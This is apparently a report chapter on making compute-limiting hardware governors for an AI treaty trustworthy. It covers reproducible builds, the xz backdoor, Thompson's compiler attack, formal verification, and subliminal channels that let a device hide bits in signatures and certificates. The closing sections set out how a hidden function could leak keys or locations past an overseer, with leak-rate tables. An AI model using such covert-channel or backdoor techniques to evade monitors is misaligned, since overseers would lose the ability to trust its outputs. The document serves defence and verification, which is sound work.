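| Security updates to the current release | 82.7% | Levsen |
| Nix packages, 2024 | Up to 93% | Reproducible Builds |
| Android apps on F-Droid | 94% of the 83% that could still be built | Nanni and colleagues |
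| Popular Python packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool | Reproducible Builds |

A governor is one small program with a few fixed inputs, so it should be easier to reproduce than the average package in a collection of tens of thousands. The Python figures mostly reflect how little effort has gone into making those packages reproducible. Dietrich and colleagues used a tool that ignores differences it can show to be harmless, which raised the share of acceptable rebuilds from equivalent source to between 60% and 79%. A treaty shouldn't allow this, because the parties would then have to trust the tool that decides which differences are harmless.

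Governors would stay in service for years, and builds can stop being reproducible in that time. All the apps in the F-Droid sample were reproducible when published, but about 78% could later be built and matched the original. Missing dependencies, the outside components that an app needs, caused 76% of the failed builds. By contrast, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann could still build more than 99% of 709,816 Nix packages from 2017 to 2023 (*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, 2025). Each state should therefore keep its own archive of every tool and library, so that it can repeat the build after the original websites have gone.

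Debian's low figure for security updates may not mean much, because it comes from only 15 faulty source packages. But two governments would be tempted to skip the comparison when a patch is urgent, which is also when a saboteur would most like them to skip it.

### Bitcoin Core's independent builders

Bitcoin Core is the main program for running the Bitcoin network, and a backdoored copy could steal users' money, so its developers have a strong reason to check its binaries. They build it with Guix, which prepares each tool from a recorded recipe. The build process first switches to the version of Guix the project has chosen, so it doesn't matter which version a builder starts with.

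Several people build each Bitcoin Core release independently, and each one signs a list of the resulting hashes and adds it to a public collection. In *guix* (2021), the developer dongcarl proposed one script that creates the signed list and another that checks a builder's files against everybody else's lists. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) notes that Bitcoin Core, like Tor Browser, tests that a new release is reproducible before publishing it.

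According to Bitcoin Core, reproducing its build takes about 16 gigabytes of free disk space, plus 8 for each type of computer the program will run on. A government could run such a build on a laptop, although it would probably choose a machine that had never been online.

Closed components are the weak point of reproducible builds. According to a guide on DEV Community, the macOS version requires a software kit from Apple, which builders obtain separately and check against a published hash. The hash ensures that everyone uses the same kit but doesn't show what is in it. A governor that included a chip maker's private driver would have the same problem.

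### The xz backdoor

On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on almost every Linux system. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and had become a maintainer. The backdoor was in two releases and let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers. Freund found it because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but few systems in ordinary use.

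The attacker had split the backdoor into two parts. The malicious program was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that unpacked it was only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that Linux distributions download and compile. When a distribution built its package for a common type of PC, the script extracted the program and added it to the finished library. Someone who read only the repository would not have seen the script.

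| Check | Would it have caught the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Two parties rebuild from the release archive and compare hashes | No. The script runs in both builds, and the hashes match |
| Someone builds from the repository and compares the result with the distributed binary | Yes, if the builds are otherwise reproducible. The script is missing, so the binaries differ |
| Someone compares the archive with the repository | Probably, if they examine every difference. Such archives normally contain extra generated files, which gave the script cover |
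| Reviewers reject any binary file whose contents nobody can explain or regenerate | Probably. The test files had no published derivation |
| Someone checks the compiler for tampering | No. The compiler was honest |

Reproducible builds would therefore have helped only if the builders had started from the right source. Treaty parties should build from the repository version that their reviewers read, identified by its hash, and not from a separately packaged release. They should also ban unexplained binary files, as they would ban unexplained constants.

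Checking existing software for this kind of mismatch is laborious. Reproducible Builds summarises a study in which Li and colleagues matched 2,984 Python packages to the exact repository versions that produced them. The usual method, which relies on version labels, worked for 85% of the packages. Auditing the rest would have required examining more than 10.3 million repository changes. A method based on the files' contents reduced that number to under 65,000.

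### Thompson's compiler

Two states that build from the right source can still get the same corrupted binary if they use the same corrupted compiler. Replacing the compiler with one built from reviewed source may not help, as Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Compilers are usually written in the language they compile, so engineers use the old compiler to build the new one. Thompson's attack exploits this. Applied to a governor, it would work like this:

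1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the governor's check, c + n ≤ L, and adds an instruction to refuse a job of size 1,234,567,891.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiles itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the resulting binary, and restores the original source.

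The source code of both the compiler and the governor is now clean, but the compiler's binary inserts the kill switch into every governor it builds. If anyone uses that binary to rebuild the compiler from its clean source, the new copy does the same. Reviewers therefore cannot find the kill switch by reading the source of either program.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the idea of a compiler that inserts hidden code to Karger and Schell's 1974 report on the security of Multics, an early operating system. Thompson built a working version that let him into another group's computers at Bell Labs. It also corrupted the disassembler, which would have shown the extra instructions. The other group never noticed, and the compiler never left the company.

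No case of the full attack on a major compiler is publicly known, though a successful one would be very hard to find. The simpler half of the attack happened in 2015, when tampered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, spread through Chinese file-sharing sites and inserted hidden code into many iPhone apps, including WeChat.

The attack is fragile because the attacker has to predict what the target code will look like, and the corrupted compiler won't recognise code that has changed too much. Wheeler warns that an attacker can compensate by planting several triggers. The parties could make prediction much harder by choosing a compiler released before they began writing the governor's code. Each party would need a copy it had kept safe since then, because an attacker could alter an old version on a download site.

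### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's method for detecting Thompson's attack uses a second compiler, T, to check a suspect compiler with binary A and published source S. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in 1998, but nobody had published a worked demonstration before Wheeler.

1. The tester compiles S with A and checks that the result is identical to A. This shows that the compiler can reproduce itself, but a corrupted one would pass too.
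2. The tester compiles S with T. The result, B, won't match A, because T chooses different instructions. But if A is honest, B should behave exactly like A, since both come from the same source.
3. The tester compiles S again, this time with B, to produce C.
4. The tester compares C with A. If they are identical, A contains nothing that is missing from S.

The method works because the tester never runs A in steps 2 and 3, so A cannot insert anything into C. If A contains a hidden change, C won't, and the two files will differ.

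T can be slow and can even contain its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect the compilation of S in the same way as A's. The method also requires T and A to interpret the language of S identically, and the compiler that S describes must always give the same output for the same input. The tester has to use the same settings throughout and trust the computer that makes the comparison.

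Under a treaty, each state could choose its own T and keep the choice secret. A saboteur in the rival state would have to corrupt every compiler that might serve as T, including any that the choosing state might write for this purpose. Wheeler points out that such a compiler needn't be fast and only has to compile one program. He also suggests that governments run these tests and publish the hashes of compilers that pass.

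In his 2005 demonstration, Wheeler used the common compiler GCC as T to check tcc, a small C compiler. The files didn't match at first, and he found the two causes only after much effort. A bug in tcc made it choose longer instructions than necessary when it had compiled itself. It also stored certain numbers in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, which left arbitrary values in the last two. Once he had corrected both faults, the files were identical. Neither fault was malicious, but two governments that distrusted each other might have spent months trading accusations over them.

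Wheeler's later dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gave a formal proof of the method and applied it to GCC, a far larger compiler. The method also detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had written and published.

A single test covers only one version of a compiler. Wheeler describes an attacker who inserts malicious code into the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. If engineers use version 2 to build version 3, the malicious code survives in the compiled version 3, even though its source is clean. The parties should therefore repeat the test whenever they change compilers, or change them rarely.

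The test can also cover the operating system, the linker and the other programs that take part in a build, if the tester treats them all as part of A. It is harder to extend to the processor, because two chips are harder to compare than two files. The states could partly address this by building on different kinds of processor. China could use Chinese Loongson processors, which Debian began to support in April 2026, and the United States could use Intel ones. Matching hashes would then make tampering by either processor unlikely. Getting the hashes to match may take some work, though. Bitcoin Core's developers, discussing a change that janb84 proposed in *guix* (2025), wanted builders to report their processor type because results may differ between build platforms.

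### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another approach, known as bootstrapping, avoids inheriting a compiler. Engineers start with a binary so small that a person can check every byte, and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source. That tool builds the next one, and so on up to a modern compiler.

The developers of Guix announced a complete chain of this kind in 2023. It starts from a 357-byte program that does little more than turn typed hexadecimal digits into a binary file. Successive tools add features until one can compile a simple form of C. The chain then passes through a small C compiler called Mes, a modified tcc and several old versions of GCC to a current one. Feather Wallet (2022), a program for the cryptocurrency Monero, uses Guix and states that its build environment can be built from source "all the way down".

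The chain still depends on some software it doesn't build. Guix runs the early steps with a prebuilt program on an existing Linux kernel. Volunteers on another project, live-bootstrap, are trying to remove more of these dependencies.

Bootstrapping also leaves reviewers with millions of lines of compiler source to read. The seed may be 357 bytes, but a backdoor in any compiler built along the way could carry through to the final one, and few people have studied the old versions closely. Two states could combine the methods by using the bootstrapped compiler as T in Wheeler's test, so that neither method has to be perfect.

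The choice of programming language affects how hard this is. C has many independent compilers. Caliptra's firmware is in Rust, whose main compiler is also written in Rust. Each version needs an earlier one to build it, in a chain that goes back more than a decade. mrustc, an alternative compiler written in C++, can shorten that chain. Before choosing a language for the governor, the parties should check that it has a second compiler. For very small programs, engineers can also prove mathematically that the binary meets its specification, without relying on the compiler.

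### Identical flaws

Matching builds do not show whether the program is free of flaws. If the reviewers had missed the 32-bit counter flaw, both states would have compiled the bypass faithfully, obtained the same hash and signed it. Levsen makes the same point about ordinary software, which reproducible builds do not make secure.

A match is also only as reliable as the agreed list of inputs. Muto and Suzaki, in work that Reproducible Builds summarises, point out that rebuilding can reproduce a compromised build without detecting it. If the build script uses a different library from the one the reviewers approved, and both states run the same script, they will get the same wrong binary. Muto and Suzaki propose recording which files a build actually reads and protecting the record against tampering. Each state could do this during its own build and investigate any file that isn't on the agreed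 list.

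## Proving that the compiled policy matches its specification

Matching builds don't show that the binary gives the right answer for every job, and even the small compute limit has too many possible inputs to test them all. The counter, c, has about 4 billion possible values and the job size, n, has about 4.3 billion, so a machine that tried a billion combinations a second would need more than 500 years to test every one. A mathematical proof covers every combination, and a computer can check each step of it.

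### Where the proof of the counter fails

The flawed program from the joint-review example checks the specification's condition, c + n ≤ L, but does so in 32-bit arithmetic. L is 4,000,000,000, and the processor in effect subtracts 4,294,967,296 (2^32) from any sum that reaches that size.

If c is 3,900,000,000 and the operator submits a job of size 500,000,000, the true sum is 4,400,000,000. The processor computes 105,032,704 instead, so the governor allows the job and the counter falls.

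An engineer who tried to prove this program correct would have to consider two kinds of job:

- Jobs where the true sum is less than 2^32. The processor's sum equals the true sum, so the program and the specification agree.
- Jobs where the true sum is 2^32 or more. This is above L, so the specification requires a refusal, and the engineer has to show that the processor's sum is also above L. But the processor's sum is c + n − 2^32. Since n is less than 2^32, the result is less than c, and c was at most L. The program therefore allows the job.

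The failed proof shows that the program allows every job that makes the sum wrap around, not just the one in the example, and that each of these jobs lowers the counter. An automatic tool would stop at the same point and print values of c and n that break the rule, and either review team could then run the program on those values.

Storing the numbers in 64 bits would not remove the flaw, because the operator could declare an n close to 2^64.

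### Proving the corrected test

The repaired program checks whether n ≤ L − c. Its proof depends on c ≤ L being an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and stays true after every step.

1. The counter starts at 0, so the invariant is true at the start.
2. When a job arrives, c is between 0 and L. The subtraction L − c therefore gives a number between 0 and L, which fits in 32 bits, so the processor's result is the true one.
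3. Adding c to both sides turns n ≤ L − c into c + n ≤ L. The program therefore allows a job exactly when the specification does.
4. If the program allows the job, it adds n to c. The new total is at most L, which is below 2^32, so the sum does not wrap around and the invariant is still true.
5. If the program refuses the job, c stays the same, and so does the invariant.

Each job preserves the invariant, so the invariant holds after any number of jobs, whatever the operator submits.

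The subtraction L − c is safe only if every other part of the program also preserves the invariant c ≤ L. Suppose the parties vote to lower the limit L to 3,500,000,000 while one chip's counter c stands at 3,900,000,000. L − c should now be −400,000,000, but a 32-bit processor gets 3,894,967,296, so the governor would allow almost any job. An engineer proving the whole program would discover this, because the proof that the routine that updates L preserves c ≤ L would fail. The program can avoid the problem by checking whether c is greater than L before it subtracts, and refusing every job if it is.

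### Methods of proof

A bounded model checker, such as the open-source tool CBMC, needs the least human work. It turns the program and the specification into one logical formula about individual bits, and a solver then searches for values that would make the program violate the specification. In the example of the counter, c and n contribute 64 unknown bits. Any values the solver finds demonstrate the flaw, and if it proves that none exist, the program meets the specification for every input. The formula grows quickly with the size of the program, and the tool follows each loop only a set number of times. The loop limit doesn't matter if the policy language has no loops.

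Deductive proof works better on larger programs but takes more human thought. The engineer gives each routine a precondition, which must be true when the routine starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. A tool works out what has to be proved, and either an automatic solver or a person using a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs) proves it. Proofs about other routines can then rely on the postcondition without anyone examining the routine's code again. Finding the invariants is the difficult part.

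An engineer can use either method to prove refinement. Refinement is transitive, so if the binary refines the C code and the C code refines the specification, the binary refines the specification.

Many projects prove something weaker than refinement, such as that a program never crashes or never reads outside its memory. Such a proof would not satisfy a treaty party, because a program could pass it and still contain a kill switch that refuses any job of size 1,234,567,891. A refinement proof against the decision clause would fail for that program, because the clause allows no exceptions.

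### What the seL4 proof cost

The best-known refinement proof is for seL4, the small operating-system kernel that Aarne and Petrie suggest as a possible basis for a governor. The seL4 team finished its first proof in July 2009. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the C code behaves as the specification describes "and nothing more", which is the guarantee an auditor wants when checking for hidden functions.

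The seL4 proof was about 200,000 lines long. Trustworthy Systems says it would fill roughly 3,500 pages, and Heiser says the seL4 proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Klein et al. (2014) broke down the work, using weekly records for some parts and rough estimates for others.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building general proof tools that other projects can reuse | 9 |
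| Proving that the C code matches the specification | 11 |
| Proving integrity (programs cannot change data without permission) | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality (programs cannot learn data without permission) | 3.4 |
| Proving that the binary matches the C code | 2 |

The kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code. Klein et al. expected that a team repeating the work on a similar kernel would need 8 person-years in all, or $127 per line. They quote an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a lower grade of security certification.

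The proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code beyond the 16 already found through student projects and an early port to another processor. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Heiser reports that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so halving the specification would cut the work to about a quarter. This is another reason to keep a governor small.

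The seL4 specification had left some choices open, such as which program runs next, and the team had to settle them before it could carry a confidentiality proof down to the code. Settling them and updating the older proofs took 18.5 person-months, almost as long as the confidentiality proofs themselves. If treaty drafters leave an output open, such as the serial number on a certificate, the two states would have to do the same kind of work later, while arguing with a rival over each choice.

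Meeting a deadline also took separate work, because the team had proved only that every call to the kernel eventually finishes, not how soon. The team's first timing analysis gave a worst case of around one second, a thousand times longer than the one-millisecond deadline suggested for the governor. After several redesigns, the calculated worst-case delay in responding to an interrupt was 481 microseconds, and the longest delay the team measured was 95 microseconds. The calculation needs exact instruction timings, and Heiser says it became outdated after Arm stopped publishing them. He says the team has recently repeated it for open-source RISC-V processors. An operator who wants a proven deadline therefore has a practical reason to ask for an open processor design.

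### Reaching the binary with a verified compiler

A proof about C code does not cover the instructions that the chip runs. One way to extend it to them is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert, a C compiler begun in the mid-2000s, comes with a proof that the output for any source program behaves as the source does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq.

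When the seL4 team tried CompCert, the kernel crashed at first because the team's linking instructions relied on the behavior of the usual compiler, GCC. This was easy to fix. The more serious obstacle was that CompCert's guarantee applies only to programs that obey the C standard. Kernel programmers deliberately break the standard in a few places, for instance when they treat a number as a memory address. CompCert translated those passages as the team expected, but its proof did not cover them.

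Rivals would also face the problem that CompCert's developers compile it with an ordinary, unproved compiler. Thompson's attack could therefore still reach the finished program through a corrupted copy of CompCert.

### Reaching the binary by checking each output

The seL4 team chose translation validation, which leaves the compiler unproved and checks what it produces. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, describe the steps:

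1. A tool reads the binary and, using a detailed formal model of the ARM processor, works out what each function does. It also produces a proof that its reading is accurate.
2. Another tool converts the C code, exactly as the earlier proof interpreted it, into the same simple form.
3. Automatic solvers try to prove, function by function, that the binary does only what the C code allows.

The check covered about 9,500 lines of the kernel's C code and 11,736 machine instructions, compiled by an unmodified copy of GCC. Every function covered by the earlier proof passed when GCC used moderate optimisation, which made the kernel 15% to 20% slower than at its usual setting. At the usual setting, Klein et al. had proved 214 of 266 functions by 2014. They found no real compiler flaw, only small disagreements about what certain C code means.

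Translation validation suits a treaty because it doesn't matter who wrote the compiler. If a corrupted compiler added an instruction to refuse a job of size 1,234,567,891, the solver would report that number as an input on which the binary and the source differ. Matching builds still help, since the states then have only one file to validate.

For a policy as small as the compute limit, the parties could leave the C code out of the proof and have a solver check the compiled instructions directly against the specification. The compiled test takes perhaps a dozen instructions to compare c with L, subtract, compare the result with n, add and store.

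### What the seL4 proof leaves out

Every proof has a trusted base, the things that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main ones for seL4. Several of these matter more for a governor than for an ordinary computer.

| Assumption | Why it matters for a governor |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The serious Caliptra flaws were in start-up code |
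| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | This code runs each time control passes into or out of the kernel |
| No other device overwrites the kernel's memory | The governor sits beside a powerful accelerator that belongs to the operator |
| The processor works as its formal model says | The operator has years of physical access to the chip |
| Secrets leak only through channels in the model | The proof excludes leaks through timing |

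Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues (2023) write in *Formal Security Verification of Hardware* that verification can in principle also catch a hardware Trojan (a malicious circuit) in a chip's design, if engineers have completely and correctly specified the whole design. They add that many project teams consider this effort prohibitive. Detecting a Trojan inserted after the design is finished requires other methods.

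The seL4 Foundation says that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, while such defects have turned up in every class of unverified kernel code. This is the developers' own account, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, and anyone who found a defect could easily publish it. In 2026 *seL4 News* announced version 17.0.0, which fixed problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs do not cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of these problems. Attackers will probably look for defects in the same places.

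The guarantees also depend on the configuration. Heiser notes that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. A new version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks was proved correct on RISC-V in 2026, but its developers have yet to extend that proof to Arm chips. If a treaty says only that the governor "uses seL4", the parties could end up with an unproved version.

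### Automatic tools on Intel's firmware

The seL4 team designed its kernel with proof in mind, but most production firmware is not written that way. In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, Beyer, Chien and colleagues studied the use of automatic verification tools on one such example, Intel's TDX Module. This open-source firmware isolates virtual machines from the rest of a server and, like a governor, receives requests from untrusted software.

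The module offers 108 functions to outside callers, and the study covered 22. For each one, the researchers wrote tests of what the official specification requires. Some tests checked that the function rejects an invalid request with the right error code, and others that it leaves certain registers unchanged or can produce each listed result. Where the firmware uses special hardware instructions, the researchers let the result be any value, which is cautious because real hardware can return only some of those values. The tests produced 418 tasks, and each of six leading tools had up to an hour of processor time per task.

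Between them, the six tools solved 245 tasks, or 59%. The symbolic-execution tool KLEE, which explores the paths through a program, solved 237 and CBMC solved 117. Three of the tools solved none. Some tasks only require a tool to show that the program can reach a certain point, so 59% is not the share of the firmware that the tools proved correct.

Many failures happened before the tools began verifying the code. Firmware often stores different kinds of data in the same memory and specifies exactly how the data is laid out, and several tools could not read such code. Some misread it without warning, which is worse than a crash because an auditor could mistake the output for a valid result. *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026) reports that the annual competition for these tools now has a firmware category, with small test cases designed to expose silent errors.

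The study took 10 to 12 person-months and covered about a fifth of the functions. It did not cover liveness. It also left out information flow, so it did not test the two-run clause that would stop a governor from leaking secrets. One promising shortcut was to remove code irrelevant to the property being checked, which let the tools finish in seconds a task they had failed to complete in an hour.

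Later work covered sequences of calls. Huang, who works at Intel, reports that a team from Intel and Princeton verified eight sequences involving 25 functions, such as starting up or destroying a protected virtual machine. The team first proved that each function matched a short summary of its effects, then used the summaries in place of the code. Without the summaries, verification exceeded a two-hour limit for every sequence.

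These results suggest that proving a chip maker's existing firmware correct would be difficult. A new governor should be easier to verify, because its programmers could avoid constructions the tools handle poorly and run the tools on every draft.

### Nvidia's use of SPARK

Nvidia has adopted formal proof for some of the firmware in its chips. In 2018 it began testing SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language, as a replacement for C in security-critical firmware. SPARK has a tool called GNATprove that tries to prove a program's stated properties automatically. AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, reported in 2022 that Nvidia had trained more than 50 developers and was shipping some SPARK components, including code that checks whether GPU firmware is authentic.

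This shows that a leading maker of AI chips can use proof in commercial products, but it gives a rival state little assurance. SPARK programmers choose how much to prove, and a common target is the absence of run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. A kill switch would meet that target. The flawed counter could also meet it, because SPARK has a number type that is meant to wrap around, and by default GNATprove does not treat wrapping in that type as an error. The rival state would need to know exactly which properties Nvidia had proved and repeat the proofs, and it can do neither while the firmware is closed.

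### Whether the defender wins in software

In the talk that set out the flexHEG requirements, Dalrymple made a strong claim for these methods, saying that if attackers and defenders both had the greatest possible capability, "the defender just wins" in software. As evidence, he said that HACMS, a programme run by the US military's research agency DARPA, had shown that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs.

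HACMS engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter using seL4 and other verified components. A professional attack team had taken control of the original quadcopter. In later trials, the attackers had the source code and full control of one compartment of the helicopter's computer but could not reach the flight controls. Heiser adds that DARPA invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and that none of them compromised it.

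The trials support a narrower claim than Dalrymple's. Much of the helicopter's software, including a full copy of Linux, was unverified, and the design worked by confining that software. The attackers also had only weeks, while a hostile state could spend years.

Studies of bugs in verified systems help show where the claim holds. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified programs for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong answers. Most were where the verified code met the unverified code around it, such as the routines for sending messages and saving files, and the others were in the specifications and the proof tools. The study found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Its testing kit, which concentrates on the boundary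 with unverified code, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Csmith generates random C programs to expose compiler errors. Sewell and colleagues report that its developers found 325 new defects in 11 compilers. Five were in the partly verified compiler CompCert, all in code that its proof did not cover at the time. The Csmith team spent about six years of processor time trying to make the verified part produce wrong code and could not.

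Dalrymple's claim therefore seems sound for code covered by a proof, if the specification is right and the assumptions are true. He excludes supply-chain attacks and is less certain about physical attacks on hardware. Both kinds of attack matter under a treaty because the operator owns the hardware. Reviewers should spend their limited time on the boundaries of the proof, which in the compute-limit example include the code that reads operation counts from the accelerator.

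### Proofs written with AI

Until recently, the main objection to proving software correct was the expense. AI systems have weakened that objection since 2025, although the evidence is still uneven.

- Software proofs: *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines a language model with conventional proof tools. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set drawn from seL4.
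- Mathematics: Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formal Proof with LLMs*, describes language models that turned 39 sections of a topology text into 78,277 lines of formal proof in 19 active days, with occasional human steering.
- New software: A summary of Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that an AI agent wrote 77,700 lines of SPARK, including encryption software. GNATprove proved 49,280 separate conditions about it. A person supervised but wrote none of the code, and the supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying it by hand.

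Kaliszyk's models produced about 4,100 lines a day. The seL4 team wrote 200,000 lines in 11 person-years, or fewer than 100 lines per person per working day. The comparison favors the models, because a textbook already contains the arguments and machine-written proofs can be wordy, but the difference is still very large.

The seL4 result needs more caution because people had already stated every theorem in the test set, and the models may have seen the published seL4 proofs during training. Klein et al. found that establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the hardest part of the original work. A model that can prove a given theorem might still struggle to find the invariants needed to verify a new program.

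Philipp's experiment is the closest to what treaty parties might do, and its result is mixed. The proofs missed several critical defects. A prover checks only the properties someone has written down, so proving many conditions does not show that they are the right ones.

AI may help most with updating proofs when programs change. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, calls proof maintenance one of the biggest burdens of formal proof, since a small change to a program can affect many proofs. The seL4 team once took a day to design and write a small new feature and up to a week to update the proof. A much larger set of features took 1.5 to 2 person-years of new proof work.

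Treaty rules would change, and Dalrymple wants policies that can change every ten minutes. No human team could write a proof that quickly for each new policy. If the kernel stays fixed and each policy only adds and compares numbers, a solver should be able to do the proof without AI. Language models would be more useful for verifying the occasional change to the kernel.

### Why proofs suit rivals

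When two rival teams review code, each has to worry about what the other noticed and kept to itself, but either team can check a formal proof without trusting whoever wrote it. A proof is a long series of small steps, and a checker confirms that each one follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. American officials could use their own computers to check a proof written by Chinese engineers, and vice versa. An AI system could write the proof for either side.

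Finding a proof can take years, but a very small program can check it mechanically. The core of the proof assistant HOL Light is about 400 lines long. The seL4 proof uses a larger assistant, Isabelle, which can export its proofs to a separate small checker. Each state could write its own checker and test it on thousands of known proofs.

A saboteur might exploit a bug in a proof checker to pass off a false proof. Sozeau and colleagues (2020) noted in *Coq Coq Correct!* that users had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. If each state uses a checker that it wrote independently, the saboteur would need a flaw that both checkers share.

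The binary step of the seL4 proof does not yet meet this standard. It relies partly on two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 Foundation says do not give the same assurance as its proof assistants. Z3 is far too large for a treaty team to audit, but some solvers can produce a certificate of their reasoning that a small program can check. For a policy that uses only addition and comparison, each state could run any such solver and check the certificate with its own program.

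An older page from the seL4 Foundation warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", so the two teams would still have to read several things themselves:

- The theorem and the definitions it uses, such as what counts as an output.
- The list of unproved assumptions. Isabelle lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on. The final version must contain none, and any other assumption needs a justification that both teams accept.
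- The preconditions. If no input can satisfy them, every claim about the program is true, because there are no cases to check. The authors should supply an example input that does satisfy them.
- The model of the processor. The proof says nothing about an instruction that behaves differently on the real chip.

The more a governor does, the more specification there is to read. The seL4 specification alone was about 4,900 lines long in 2009, and few diplomats or lawyers could follow any of it. The three clauses of the compute limit fit on one page, and a negotiator could check them with an hour's help from an engineer.

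## Hidden messages in permitted outputs

Even a governor whose code both states have proved correct must answer each job and sign certificates that the operator has kept the limit. If any detail of these outputs can vary, a hidden function could use it to pass information to someone who knows where to look, without the operator noticing.

A covert channel sends information through something that isn't meant to carry it, such as the timing of a reply. Cryptographers call it a subliminal channel when the carrier is a cryptographic value, such as a signature. The idea of subliminal channels came out of work on verifying arms treaties.

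### Counting missiles without finding them

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman nuclear missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* puts the number of missiles at 100. Trucks would have moved the missiles between silos at random, so a Soviet first strike would have had to destroy all 1,000 silos.

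ScienceBlogs (2018) describes the proposed counting device as a sealed unit in each silo, with sensors, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. Each unit would sign a one-bit answer, "missile" or "no missile". The Americans would read the answer before passing it to Moscow, but they could not forge the signature. They would have been in the position of a governor's operator, with a rival's device on their territory.

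Gustavus Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which was helping to design the hardware. He realised that the Soviets could build the module so that its signatures carried extra bits. Ten bits would be enough to identify one silo in the field, because they have 1,024 possible values.

The NSA thought the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice, according to ScienceBlogs. The scheme was dropped, which Simmons attributed to its cost. Simmons linked the scheme to SALT II, the arms treaty that the two countries signed in 1979, but a reader of the blog objected that SALT II did not limit Minuteman missiles this way, and Simmons may have confused them with the later MX. The weakness he found does not depend on which missile it was.

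### The prisoners' problem

Simmons later restated the weakness as a puzzle. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through messages that their warden carries and reads, so they have to plan an escape in messages that look innocent. The warden may also forge messages to trap them, so they insist on authenticating what they write. With a governor, the hidden function and its accomplice abroad are the prisoners, and the operator is the warden.

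*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) sets out the simplest solution, in which every message has two valid encrypted forms. The sender uses one form to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The warden decrypts whichever form arrives, finds the expected message and passes it on.

Ordinary digital signatures can hide much more. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer has a secret key, u, and picks a new random number, r, for each message, m. The numbers p and w are public. The signature consists of two numbers, x and y:

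- x = w^r (mod p)
- y is the number that satisfies m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

To hide a message, the signer uses it in place of r. An accomplice who knows u can solve the second equation for r, and everyone else sees a valid signature. Simmons calculated that such a signature can carry as many hidden bits as the open message contains.

That method requires the accomplice to have the signing key, which would also let them forge signatures. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a method that doesn't need the key. The signer and the accomplice agree on a place in the signature, such as bits 72 to 81, and the signer tries random numbers until those ten bits match the hidden message. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is little work for a modern chip. If the signer first scrambles the message with a secret the two share, nobody else can distinguish the ten bits from random ones.

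### How much a certificate can hide

A governor that can choose k bits freely in each certificate and sends m certificates a day can leak k × m bits a day.

The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so 29 bits are enough to place a chip within one square kilometre. The governor would need access to its location, which it would have if the parties adopted Dalrymple's proposal that chips find their position from satellite signals. A typical cryptographic key has 256 bits.

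| Free choice in each certificate | Certificates | Time to leak a location | Time to leak a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (two valid signatures) | 1 a day | 29 days | 256 days |
| 10 bits (the signer searches for a suitable signature) | 1 a day | 3 days | 26 days |
| 10 bits | 1 an hour | 3 hours | 26 hours |
| 32 bits (a free serial number) | 1 a day | 1 day | 8 days |
| 200 bits (most of a signature's random number) | 1 a day | 1 day | 2 days |

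Leaking a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 4,000 years if each of the 25,000 chips in the compute-limit example leaked 200 bits a day. But a rival that had already copied the encrypted model from a network would need the chips to leak only the key.

A shared key can also leak faster when there are more chips. If every governor held the same 256-bit key and signed its own daily certificate, 256 governors could leak it in one day by hiding one bit each. The flexHEG designers propose that the governors add up their counts and sign a single statement, which leaves far fewer places to hide data.

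### Signatures that leave no choice

The most direct defence is a signature scheme that accepts only one signature for each message, so k is zero. Where hidden messages would be unacceptable, *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA, an older scheme that can work without random numbers.

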